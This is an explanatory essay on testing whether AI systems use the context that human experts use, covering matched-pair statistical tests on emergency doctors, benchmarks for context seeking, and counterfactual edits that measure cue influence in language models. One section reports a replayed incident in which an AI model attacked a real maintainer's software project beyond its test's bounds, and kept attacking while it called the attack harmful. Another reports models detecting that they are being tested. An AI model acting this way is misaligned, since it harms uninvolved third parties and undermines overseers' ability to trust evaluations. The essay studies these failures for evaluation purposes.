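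She could beat it if she knew something else, and Meehl gave a famous example. Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the 90%. Meehl accepted that people notice such things, but wanted to check how often their exceptions turn out to be right.

An expert who spots every broken leg has information a formula lacks, but can still be less accurate than the formula. In an invented example, an observer predicts whether Glotz will go to the movies on each of 1,000 Fridays, and an injury keeps him home on 10 of them. A formula that always predicts the movies is right 900 times. The observer catches all 10 injuries, but also predicts a night in on 50 other Fridays because Glotz looks tired, and he goes to the movies on 45 of those. Compared with the formula, the observer gains 15 correct predictions and loses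 45, for a total of 870.

Real clinicians also make unnecessary exceptions. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compares seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In four of the seven, clinicians who stuck to their own answer against the AI's were wrong more often than right. On knee scans, they were right 202 times and wrong 238, but on videos of growths in the bowel, they were right 954 times and wrong 251. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so the counts are a better guide to how clinicians handle disagreement than to what real systems miss.

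These counts don't reveal private information either. Two people who read the same scan will each sometimes be right when the other is wrong, even though neither has seen anything extra.

Alur and colleagues separate accuracy from information with a toy model. The outcome is

$$Y = X + U + \varepsilon_1,$$

where $X$ is evenly spread between −2 and 2, $U$ is evenly spread between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon_1$ is random noise with a variance of 1. The algorithm sees only $X$, so its best prediction is $X$. The expert sees both $X$ and $U$ but registers only whether each is positive or negative:

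$$\hat{Y} = \text{sign}(X) + \text{sign}(U) + \varepsilon_2.$$

The last term is the expert's own inconsistency, which also has a variance of 1. The algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Even the best rescaling of the expert's predictions lowers their error only to 1.92, so the algorithm is still much more accurate.

A second expert, who ignores $U$ and predicts $\text{sign}(X) + \varepsilon_2$, also has a mean squared error of 2.67, because the first expert's crude use of $U$ adds as much error as it removes. But only the first expert's predictions can reduce the algorithm's error. If the algorithm subtracts $\text{sign}(X)$ from the first expert's prediction and adds a quarter of what remains to its own, its error falls from 1.33 to about 1.21.

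### Swapping the decisions of matched patients

The test asks whether the expert's decision and the outcome are conditionally independent given the AI's inputs. In symbols, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0: Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $\hat{Y}$ is the expert's decision and $X$ is everything the AI receives. Evidence against this hypothesis is evidence of private information. The procedure is as follows:

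1. Find pairs of cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible, using each case only once.
2. Add up the expert's mistakes in these cases. This total is the real loss.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision meant for the other. Leave the outcomes alone and add up the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000, to get 1,000 shuffled losses.
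5. Work out the share of shuffled losses that are lower than the real one, settling each tie with another coin toss. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

Under the null hypothesis, the expert's decisions for two patients with identical inputs are interchangeable, so the real loss should be equally likely to rank anywhere among the losses from shuffled decisions. If it is lower than nearly all of them, the expert was telling apart patients whose inputs are identical.

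Alur and colleagues ran the test on 100 simulated datasets from the toy model, each with 1,000 cases. At the usual 5% threshold, the test detected the expert's use of $U$ in 94% of them. When they matched cases on both $X$ and $U$, which left nothing to detect, it gave a false alarm in 3%.

### What the emergency doctors knew

The real data cover 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Alur and colleagues treated a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome. They counted an outcome as adverse if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had an adverse outcome. The table compares the doctors with two ways of using the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which has nine inputs.

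| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

With a cut-off of 7, the score is 79% accurate, compared with 55% for the doctors, but using it would mean sending home more than a quarter of the patients who went on to have an adverse outcome. The doctors accepted many unnecessary admissions to avoid this, so much of the gap in accuracy reflects how they weighed unnecessary admissions against missed adverse outcomes, rather than what they knew. At the guideline cut-off of 1, which gives a fairer comparison, the score is ahead by five percentage points.

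We can learn more about the doctors' knowledge from the matched pairs. The smallest version, with 100 pairs identical on all nine inputs, is simple enough to check by hand. Swapping the two decisions in a pair changes the number of mistakes only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. Only six pairs met both conditions. The doctors had admitted the right patient in five of them, so swapping any of those would add two mistakes. In the sixth they had admitted the wrong one, so a swap would remove two.

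Six coin tosses have 64 equally likely results:

- The shuffled loss is lower than the real one only if the sixth pair swaps and the other five don't, which is 1 result.
- The losses tie if no pair swaps (1 result), or if the sixth pair and exactly one of the others swap (5 results). That makes 6 ties, and half of them count.

The p-value is therefore $(1 + 3)/64 = 0.0625$. Alur and colleagues reported 0.061 from 1,000 random shuffles. Counting every tie against the doctors would give 7/64, or 0.11, so the 100 pairs provide suggestive evidence at best.

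With 500 identical pairs, the doctors admitted the right patient in 21 pairs and the wrong one in 2. The same counting gives a p-value of about 1 in 56,000, far below the smallest value that 1,000 shuffles can produce. With 1,000 identical pairs, the counts were 42 and 2. The result also doesn't depend on how bad one thinks each kind of mistake is, because every swap that changes the number of mistakes adds or removes both one missed patient and one unnecessary admission.

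This is strong evidence that the doctors used information missing from the nine inputs, but much weaker evidence about how often that information matters. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs, a swap would have changed nothing, often because the doctors had admitted both patients. The test also doesn't identify the missing information. Blood thinners are a plausible explanation, but the data don't show that they were the reason.

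The explanation could simply be rounding. The score reduces blood tests, blood pressure and pulse to a few levels, so two patients can have the same inputs while one has a noticeably lower haemoglobin. A doctor who looked at the original number would then count as having private information. Alur and colleagues checked this by pairing patients on the unrounded values. The doctors still did well, getting 23 pairs right and 3 wrong out of 500, so rounding probably isn't the full explanation, although no two patients matched exactly.

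The conclusion applies to any algorithm restricted to those nine inputs, however sophisticated, but not to a language model that reads the whole record, since the record may contain some of what the doctors knew.

### Whether the extra information could change the decision

A positive result doesn't guarantee that asking the doctor would improve decisions, because information is only useful if it can change the best action (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026, *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*).

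Suppose correctly admitting a patient is worth 5 points, correctly sending one home is worth 1, and mistakes are worth nothing. Admission is the better choice whenever the risk of an adverse outcome is above 1/6. The AI puts a patient's risk at 20% and recommends admission. A doctor who talks to the patient will revise the risk to either 30% or 10%, with equal probability. At 30%, admission is still the better choice. At 10%, sending the patient home is worth 0.9 points on average and admission only 0.5, so the doctor gains 0.4 by overriding the AI's recommendation. This happens half the time, so the conversation is worth 0.2 points on average.

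If both correct decisions were worth 1 point, the threshold would be 50%. The patient would go home at 10%, 20% or 30%, and the same conversation would be worth nothing. Shah and colleagues call the quantity in this example boundary regret:

$$BR = \max_a R(a, p') - R(a_0, p').$$

Here $p'$ is the risk after hearing from the human, $a_0$ is the action the AI chose without the human, and $R(a, p')$ is the average reward for action $a$ at that risk. The paper proves that the average boundary regret equals the value of consulting the human, provided the human's information is used ideally.

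They then applied the measure to five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. On average, adding a radiologist's reading considerably improved the AI's prediction. But under a reward scheme that penalized false alarms five times as heavily as missed cases, the reading had no estimated effect on the best action for 18 of the 25 radiologist-condition pairs.

A fact that improves a prediction but could never change the decision doesn't count as context for that decision, so an AI can decide just as well without the fact. This is less of a problem for the bleeding study than it would be for a study of probability estimates, because the doctors' information showed up in whom they admitted. But a hospital that cared only about avoiding missed bleeds might admit all of those patients regardless of that information.

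### When the AI receives too much to match

Finding identical patients was possible because the score has only nine inputs, all rounded. Even so, most matches were in small groups. In a second paper on the same hospitals' data, Alur and colleagues sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups with identical inputs, most with only a handful of people. A language model may receive forty pages of notes, and no two patients have identical notes.

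Pairing patients who are similar but not identical is risky, because the expert may be responding to a difference that is also in the AI's inputs. In one simulation, Alur and colleagues created 500 cases with three inputs and an expert who used only those inputs. When they forced all the cases into pairs, the test wrongly detected private information every time. Using fewer, closer pairs reduces false alarms but makes real private information harder to detect. Other statistical methods handle many inputs better, but they all require assumptions about the data.

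Small samples cause the opposite error, where the test misses an expert who uses information the AI doesn't receive. In another simulation, the inputs carried no information about the outcome, and each pair contained one patient who would have an adverse outcome and one who wouldn't. With 1,200 cases, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who picked the right patient about 60% of the time. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the same chance of detection. A negative result from 200 cases is therefore weak evidence that the AI receives all the information the expert uses.

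The second paper's method doesn't require exact matching. It groups patients whom no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully tell apart, even if their inputs differ, and then checks whether the doctors' decisions still predict outcomes within each group. For decision trees with at most three questions in a row, this reduced more than 5,000 possible combinations of inputs to seven groups.

Grouping also makes it easier to see how much the expert adds. In a hypothetical group where half the patients have an adverse outcome, an algorithm that can't tell them apart gives everyone a 50% risk, for a mean squared error of 0.25. If doctors admit half the group, and 60% of those they admit have an adverse outcome compared with 40% of the rest, including their decisions in the prediction lowers the error to 0.24. The improvement is real but small, and a p-value alone would not show its size.

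The simplest way to apply this to a language model is to group patients by the risk it predicts for them. A positive result could mean either that the doctors know something that isn't in the record, or that the record contains it and the model failed to use it. Once the tester has a candidate for the missing cue, they can search the record for it to tell which explanation is right.

### When the outcome is missing or the decision changes it

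Sometimes the outcome exists for only some cases. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it can't tell whether its loan officer was right to refuse. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The bleeding study largely avoided it because the hospitals could see whether discharged patients came back, although they couldn't see visits to hospitals outside the system.

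Decisions that change the outcome are harder to deal with. Suppose a doctor admits a patient because she takes blood thinners, and early treatment prevents a serious bleed. If the data show only that she was fine, admitting her looks like a mistake. Private information that saved lives could therefore look useless or even harmful. The same problem arose in the pneumonia data, where intensive care made asthma look protective.

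Alur and colleagues reduced this problem by counting an urgent procedure as an adverse outcome, so a patient whom doctors treated successfully still counts as having needed admission. But this could cause the opposite error, making the doctors' decisions look better informed than they were, because admission may itself make the recorded outcome more likely. Someone in a hospital bed is more likely to get an urgent procedure than someone at home whose bleeding stops by itself. A gastrointestinal specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, which reduces this effect but may not remove it completely. Alur and colleagues list decisions that affect outcomes as an important limitation of the test.

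### Value judgements and the two-judge variant

The matched-pair test needs an outcome to compare a decision with, and some decisions have no outcome that could prove them right. If a doctor lets an 84-year-old patient go home because she wants to sleep in her own bed, neither her survival nor her death would show whether the doctor gave her wish the proper weight.

A second person's judgement can take the place of the outcome. The following variant is a derivation from the same logic, not an established method. Two people judge the same cases separately, and the tester checks whether they agree more than the AI's inputs can explain. With $H_1$ and $H_2$ as their decisions, the null hypothesis becomes

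$$H_1 \perp H_2 \mid X.$$

Suppose two people decide whether to admit the same group of patients, for whom the AI's inputs are identical. If each person used only those inputs, plus their own random inconsistency, their decisions would be unrelated. If each admitted 60% of the patients, they would agree by chance in $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of cases. Agreement well above 52% would mean that both were responding to something the inputs leave out.

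The swapping procedure also works here. The tester pairs cases with identical inputs and keeps the pairs in which each judge admitted one patient and discharged the other. Under the null hypothesis, the two judges should admit the same patient in about half of these pairs. The chance that they would do so in at least 15 of 18 pairs is 988/262,144, or about 0.4%.

For this to work, both judges must have the same information missing from the AI's input. For example, they could watch a recording of the doctor's conversation with the patient, while the AI receives only the chart. The judges must not confer or see each other's decisions.

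The main weakness is that the shared influence may be a bias. Two doctors might both take a well-dressed patient's wishes more seriously. Two Louisiana judges who sentenced in the same week might both be upset about the same football result. Having each pair decide in different weeks would remove the influence of the football result but not of the patient's clothes. The variant shows that something unrecorded influences both people, but someone still has to find out what it is and decide whether it is a good reason.

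The variant can also miss things. In a simple model, each judge's leaning towards admission is

$$H_i = f_i(X) + a_i U + e_i,$$

where $U$ is the unrecorded cue, $a_i$ is the weight that judge $i$ gives it and $e_i$ is that judge's own inconsistency. For patients with the same inputs, the covariance between the two judges is then

$$\text{Cov}(H_1, H_2 \mid X) = a_1 a_2 \, \text{Var}(U \mid X).$$

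If one judge cares about the patient's wish and the other ignores it, the product $a_1 a_2$ is zero and the test detects nothing, even though the first judge is using information the AI lacks. If the two judges respond to it in opposite ways, they will agree less often than chance. This is a serious drawback when the values involved are contested. Recruiting several judges and comparing every pair would help, because some are likely to share a view.

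### Reviewing disagreements to name the cue

Once a test has detected private information, the next step is to find out what it is. The best cases to start with are those where the human and the AI decided differently, along with any matched pairs that the doctors told apart correctly. A reviewer reads everything known about each case, talks to the decision-maker if possible, and looks for a fact that would explain the difference and is missing from the AI's input.

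It makes sense to also review disagreements in which the AI was right. In the knee-scan study described by Campagner and colleagues, the clinicians' first answer was right and the AI's wrong 223 times, while the reverse happened 284 times. Reviewers who saw only the 223 cases might think that a cue the clinicians used gave them insight, even if it misled them just as often.

Reviewers can easily invent explanations, as the stocking shoppers did. One safeguard is to hide the outcome and both decisions from them, and to mix in cases where the human and the AI agreed. If reviewers name blood thinners as important just as often in those cases, the drug doesn't explain the disagreements. Another safeguard is to test the cue they name. The tester records whether each patient takes blood thinners, adds this to the inputs and repeats the matched-pair test, so that the patients in each pair either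 both take the drug or both don't. If blood thinners fully explained the 21 pairs against 2, the doctors' advantage should disappear. If it only shrinks, the inputs still lack something the doctors use.

In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) measure how much a candidate cue could add. They calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the AI's predictions alone, and then with the predictions and the cue together. The difference is the cue's information gain. They repeat the calculation with human decisions in place of the AI's predictions.

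They tried it on data from an experiment in which people and an AI judged whether videos were genuine or fake. Of seven features, a flickering face had the largest information gain over the people's decisions and the smallest over the AI's predictions. The people had made little use of this clue, while the AI had already used most of the information in it. A cue the AI never receives, such as blood thinners, would ideally show the reverse pattern, with a large gain over the AI's predictions and a small one over the doctors' decisions. A small gain is ambiguous, though, because the cue may be of little use for the task.

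### Testing whether the AI asks

If the AI can question the patient, the tester should also check whether it notices that important information is missing and asks for it.

HealthBench, a widely used set of health conversations for testing language models, covers part of this through context seeking, one of its seven themes. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes context seeking as recognising that key information is missing and asking for whatever would help most. According to *MoveBench* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark for sports and health coaching, OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians, and physicians wrote the marking criteria. Most of the HealthBench conversations are synthetic.

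Training seems to improve a model's ability to seek missing information. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that its medical language model scored 65.1 overall on HealthBench, against 63.3 for GPT-5.2-High. The model improved on its predecessor especially in context seeking and context awareness. The paper attributes these gains to training on medical consultations, which taught the model to ask about missing history and risk factors. This explanation is reasonable, but the training also changed other things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the consultations.

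Small models can do fairly well. A version of *MedPsy* (2026) with about 4 billion parameters scored 71.7 for context seeking and 74.0 overall. These scores aren't comparable with Baichuan's because a different language model graded the responses. On the harder HealthBench questions, context awareness was one of the two weakest areas for both sizes of MedPsy.

Newer general-purpose models don't always do better on this kind of conversation. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested models on the mental-health conversations in HealthBench and found that the newest release in each leading family scored below its predecessor. For instance, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the models got worse at asking questions, but they are a good reason to test each new version.

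A benchmark average also can't show whether the AI would ask about the cue that matters in a particular decision. To test this, the tester can take complete cases in which the cue is known to matter, make a copy of each with the cue removed, and compare how often the AI asks for it in each version. If it asks about blood thinners in 80 of 100 cases where the record doesn't mention them and in 5 of 100 where it does, it is responding to the missing information. If the figures are 80 and 78, it probably asks regardless of what the record contains. Routine questions still get the information, but they take up the patient's time, and an AI that asks about a drug already listed may not have taken in the record.

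The tester must also decide how the simulated patient responds to the AI's question. A patient who gives the answer at the first hint makes the task too easy. Real patients may not know that their tablets are blood thinners, so the AI might have to ask what each tablet is for.

Removing known cues can't test for the ones nobody has listed, such as a closed bridge on the patient's only route back to the hospital. An open question like "Is there anything that would make it hard for you to come back tonight?" could bring that up, and testers can plant similarly unusual facts in simulated patients to see whether the AI's questions uncover them. Some information can't be obtained by asking. A patient who looks grey and sweaty may say that she feels fine, and an AI that receives only text can't see how she looks.

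## Testing whether the AI's decisions respond to the information it receives

A tester can find out whether a fact in the AI's input influences its decision by building a matched pair. For example, they could take the record of a patient with bleeding who uses a blood thinner, make a copy that replaces the blood thinner with a hay fever tablet, and ask the AI whether to admit the patient in each version. Each pair in the test for private information consisted of two real patients, but here both versions come from one patient, so any difference in the decision must come from the edit or from chance.

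### Building and running matched pairs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a real case from the case population and change one cue. Replacing the cue usually works better than deleting it, because the length and layout stay the same.
2. Ask for a decision on each version many times, starting a new session each time.
3. In other sessions, ask whether the cue is present, again for both versions.
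4. Run the unchanged version a second time, to see how much the decisions vary without any edit.

The influence of the cue in that case is

$$I = P(\text{admit} \mid \text{cue present}) - P(\text{admit} \mid \text{cue absent}),$$

with the rest of the record the same in both terms. If the AI recommends admission in 46 of 50 sessions when the record lists the blood thinner and in 31 of 50 when it doesn't, the influence is 92% − 62%, or 30 percentage points.

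Questions about the cue should be asked in separate sessions, because asking whether the patient takes a blood thinner draws attention to the drug and may give it more influence on the model's decision than it would otherwise have had. The questions should also cover both versions of the case, or a model that always answers yes would get full marks.

An average over many cases can hide effects that point in opposite directions. Averaging the sizes of the effects and ignoring their signs avoids this, but it also counts differences produced by chance. With eight sessions per version and a 50% chance of admission in each, a cue with no influence will appear to shift the admission rate by an average of about 20 percentage points in one direction or the other. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by rerunning every unchanged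 case and measuring how much the choices change.

A model may also favour one option without a cue. Suppose it picks the first option on a list 60% of the time without a cue and 70% of the time when a cue favours that option. The cue's influence is 10 percentage points, and a tester who looked only at the 70% would badly overestimate it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore treats subtracting the rate without a cue as essential.

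The choice of cases also affects the result. Any doctor would admit a patient who is vomiting large amounts of blood, whatever tablets she takes, so two versions of her record that differ only in her tablets should lead the AI to the same decision. Borderline cases reveal more, but they overstate how often the cue matters across all cases, so it makes sense to report results for borderline cases and for the whole case population separately.

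Machine-learning researchers have used edited test cases for years. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the name "shortcut learning" for the problem that Russell's image recognisers illustrate. That year, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets to expose such shortcuts. To make a contrast set, the experts who built a test dataset altered its items slightly, typically so that the right answer changed. Models scored up to 25% lower on some of the altered sets. But a contrast set needs a right answer for each version, and for the many decisions that don't have one, the tester needs to know what people would do.

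### Running the same pairs on people

Whether an influence of 30 points is too much, too little or about right depends on how much the same edit changes doctors' decisions, so testers should have doctors decide on the same records. An AI that starts each session afresh can be given both versions of a case, but a doctor who saw both might notice the edit and guess the test's purpose. Each doctor should therefore get one version of each case, chosen at random.

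Because doctors' time is expensive, the human figure is usually less certain than the AI's. If 20 doctors each judge 20 cases, and half the doctors see each version, there are 200 decisions per version. The margin of error on the influence is about 10 percentage points either way, and probably somewhat more because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. Halving the margin would take about four times as many decisions.

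*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) made this kind of comparison in law. It gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case from an earlier experiment on judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Students in the earlier experiment had responded the same way, while professional judges had shown the opposite pattern. Prompts designed to make the model act more like a human judge did not work.

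Someone who tested only the model would probably have been satisfied, since courts are supposed to follow precedent. Whether the difference counts against the model depends on whose use of context is the standard. Few judges would give sympathy for a defendant as their reason for a ruling, so under the rule suggested earlier, it may not belong on the list of cues. Posner and Saran also had only 31 federal judges to compare the model with, so if the groups were about equal, each comparison set about 15 judges against 16. For a ruling that could easily go either way, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is around 35 percentage points.

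### Cues that a model identifies and doesn't use

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured identification and influence separately in 13 language models, using 500 fictional scenarios. In the scenarios that test a source's track record, two observers disagree about a simple fact, such as where something is or which schedule applies. In the text, later checks confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports and four of the other's eight. A second version swaps only the track records. The researchers measure identification by asking the model which observer has the better track record, and influence by asking it in a separate session which answer to support.

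If the first observer reports A and the second reports B, the influence of the track records is

$$\Delta = P(\text{B} \mid \text{second observer better}) - P(\text{B} \mid \text{first observer better}).$$

A model that always sides with the better track record scores 100 points, and one that ignores track records scores 0. The table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most closely controlled scenarios. The fourth column shows how much the models' choices changed when the reports came from separate pieces of evidence rather than one shared piece. The last column shows accuracy when the text included a trusted record that settled the question.

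| Model | Identified the better track record | Influence of track record (points) | Influence of separate evidence (points) | Accuracy once verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 96.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 98.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 100% |

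When the facts were in dispute, Qwen3.8-27B made the same choice whichever observer had the better track record, while GPT-6 Sol switched every time. The second and last columns don't show this difference, and these models look nearly interchangeable there. GPT-5.4 responded weakly to track records but strongly to whether the evidence was separate, so a low score for track record doesn't mean that a model used none of the information.

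Zhang and colleagues treat these disputed cases as having no single right answer, but a rough calculation suggests that track records should matter a lot. If each observer's chance of being right matches their track record, and exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of the better observer are (7/8 × 4/8) to (1/8 × 4/8), or 7 to 1. A decision-maker who always picks the likelier answer would score 100 points. One who picks each answer as often as it is likely to be true would choose the better observer's answer 87.5% of the time and score 75. Eight reports are a small sample, so a cautious reader would use lower odds, but an influence of zero is hard to defend. The study didn't test people, so we can't tell from it which model is closest to human judgement.

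GPT-6 Sol could score 100 points while giving track records only a little weight, because a small weight is enough to decide the choice when everything else is evenly balanced.

Failure to identify the cue can't explain the low scores. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios where Qwen3.8-27B identified the better track record in both versions, the influence was still 0.0. But when both observers had the same track record, the model recognised the tie in 3% of cases or fewer. A tester who asks only questions with a clear winner may therefore overestimate how well a model has taken in the facts.

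### Changing a cue's influence

Zhang and colleagues also tried to get three Qwen models to use the information the models had identified. They added text to every scenario but no new evidence. One version restated the relevant facts in plain prose, another listed them by source in a ledger, and a third combined the ledger with a general rule for weighing evidence. For comparison, they also tested irrelevant text about as long as the ledger. The table shows how much track records influenced the two larger models, in points.

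| Added to the scenario | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts as a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighing rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped, but organising them made little further difference. The rule had by far the largest effect. In the smallest of the three models, nothing raised the influence of track records above 0.6 points, although the rule increased the influence of separate evidence from 36.2 points with the ledger alone to 58.2. All three models were 100% accurate in the verified cases throughout.

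A fact's influence on the decision depends on the instructions as well as the model, so a hospital that rewrites its instructions has to run the test again. These results also support asking the identification questions separately from the decision. Asking about a fact brings it up again, much as restating it does, and in one model bringing a fact up again was enough to raise the fact's influence from 1 point to 26.

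### A replay of a real incident

That study used artificial scenarios, but the same gap has appeared in a real incident. During a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the test. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. Partway through a long task, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They either let the model carry on or asked it about the target and the limits of the task.

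With about four additions, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful and out of bounds. The model still continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions.

They then added a section that explicitly ruled out the attack, and the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. As with the weighing rule, an instruction about what to do changed the model's behavior much more than the facts did. The facts may still have had an effect the test couldn't detect. If they made the model less inclined to attack, but not by enough to stop it, the attack rate would have stayed at 100%.

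Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of the gap in three models. They suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't have the training details needed to check.

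This is a failure of value context as much as factual context, since the model could describe its action as harmful to someone and still take it. Asking an AI which action is right is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do.

### Unrealistic edits and edits that change two cues

Editing a case can make it look like a test, and the AI may then behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In a related experiment with 100 simulated security tasks, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated.

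A model's suspicion that a scenario isn't real can bias the result in either direction. The model may attack more readily if it believes its target is imaginary, or hold back if it suspects a test of its conduct. In the 100 tasks, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't say how much of this drop came from better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect a test of alignment.

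Edited medical records can have a milder form of this problem. If a record lists a blood thinner but mentions no heart condition or blood clot, a careful reader may suspect a mistake and discount the entry. The decision then stays the same because the edit was implausible, not because the reader overlooked the drug. One check is to show doctors both versions and ask which one was edited. If they pick correctly much more than half the time, the edit isn't realistic enough.

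Making the edit more realistic can introduce a second difference between the two versions. Suppose the tester adds an irregular heartbeat to explain why the patient takes a blood thinner. If the decision changes, either the heartbeat or the drug could be the reason. The tester could avoid this by giving the patient an irregular heartbeat in both versions and having her take the blood thinner in one but choose not to in the other.

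Some second cues are easy to overlook, such as when an extra sentence makes the record longer and moves later text further down. *What Would Falsify It?* keeps the structure, length and position of the text the same across the versions it compares. This precaution is useful because even irrelevant text can change a model's behaviour. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the order of the two reports moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 41.8 points, but by only 16.0 points when the irrelevant text was added.

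### When either of two cues is enough

Removing one cue at a time can miss cues that influence the decision. Suppose an AI admits a patient if she takes blood thinners or if her haemoglobin is low. If both are true of this patient, removing either cue alone won't change the decision.

| | Low haemoglobin | Normal haemoglobin |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a blood thinner | Admit | Admit |
| Takes no blood thinner | Admit | Discharge |

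The tester starts at the top left. Removing only the drug doesn't change the decision, and neither does making only the haemoglobin normal. Each cue therefore seems to have no influence, although the two are the AI's only reasons for admitting her. The fourth version shows that this is a mistake, because the AI doesn't admit her when both cues are gone.

This is a two-by-two design. The drug's influence is 0 points when haemoglobin is low and 100 points when it is normal, for an average of 50. The difference between those two figures is the interaction. With 1 for admission and 0 for discharge, it is

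$$(1 - 1) - (1 - 0) = -1.$$

An AI that really ignored both cues would make the same decision in all four versions, and the interaction would be 0. Conversely, if the AI admitted only patients who had both cues, removing either one would change the decision, and each cue would seem to account for all of it.

In long records, a single cue can have the same problem because it appears in several places. The blood thinner may be on the drug list, in a clinic letter and in the referral note. Deleting it from the drug list leaves the other two mentions, so if the decision doesn't change, the tester can't tell whether the AI took the drug into account. The tester also has to look for indirect signs of the drug, such as an appointment at a clinic that monitors blood thinners.

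Testing every combination of cues quickly becomes impractical, since ten cues have 1,024 combinations. Removing cues one at a time and in pairs requires only 56 versions, including the original. This is enough to find any two cues that can substitute for each other, but finding three such cues would require removing all three at once.

Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring the average influence of a cue. With the same number of decisions on each of the four versions, the margin of error is twice as large for the interaction, so matching the precision takes four times as many decisions. Small studies can easily show interactions that aren't real. In a pilot, Zhang and colleagues saw a large interaction between the quality of the evidence and whether it was separate, but the main test didn't confirm it.

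Their results for GPT-6 Sol show that a cue's influence can depend heavily on what else is in the case. In a design that varied track records, quality and separate evidence together, basing two reports on separate evidence instead of the same evidence moved the model's choices by 0.7 points, but in another arrangement it moved them by 42.3. This is probably because track records moved choices by 94.3 points in the first design, which left hardly any room for other cues to affect them. A tester who used only the first design would have concluded that the model's choices didn't depend on whether the two reports came from the same evidence.

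### Responding to cues that should not matter

Matched pairs can also reveal the opposite fault, in which an irrelevant cue changes the decision. Track records barely affected Qwen3.5-27B's choices, but the model favoured whichever report came last in the text. On the 300 closely controlled scenarios, changing the order of the reports moved its choices by 44 points. The design separated this order from the timing of the events, so it should have had no effect.

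Much of the work on irrelevant cues concerns AI judges, language models that grade other systems' output. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) sets a standard it calls cue invariance. If a tester changes only the label on a summary, the judge's decisions and the measurable features of its explanations should stay the same. The study also uses placebo labels, which can help distinguish a response to a label's content from a response to the presence of any label.

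Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models then commonly used as judges. Each model compared 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added labels saying, for example, that one answer dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points, compared with 16 points for Gemini. Swapping "expert" and "unknown source" moved GPT-4o by 18 points. The models' explanations never mentioned the labels.

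The smaller shifts in that study, of 3 to 5 points, are only a handful of answers out of 100 and could easily be chance. Dates also shifted GPT-4o's choices between stories by 16 points, and fiction doesn't go out of date as factual answers can. A date could arguably be relevant to a factual question for that reason, though the judge had both answers in full and the text was the same whichever date it carried.

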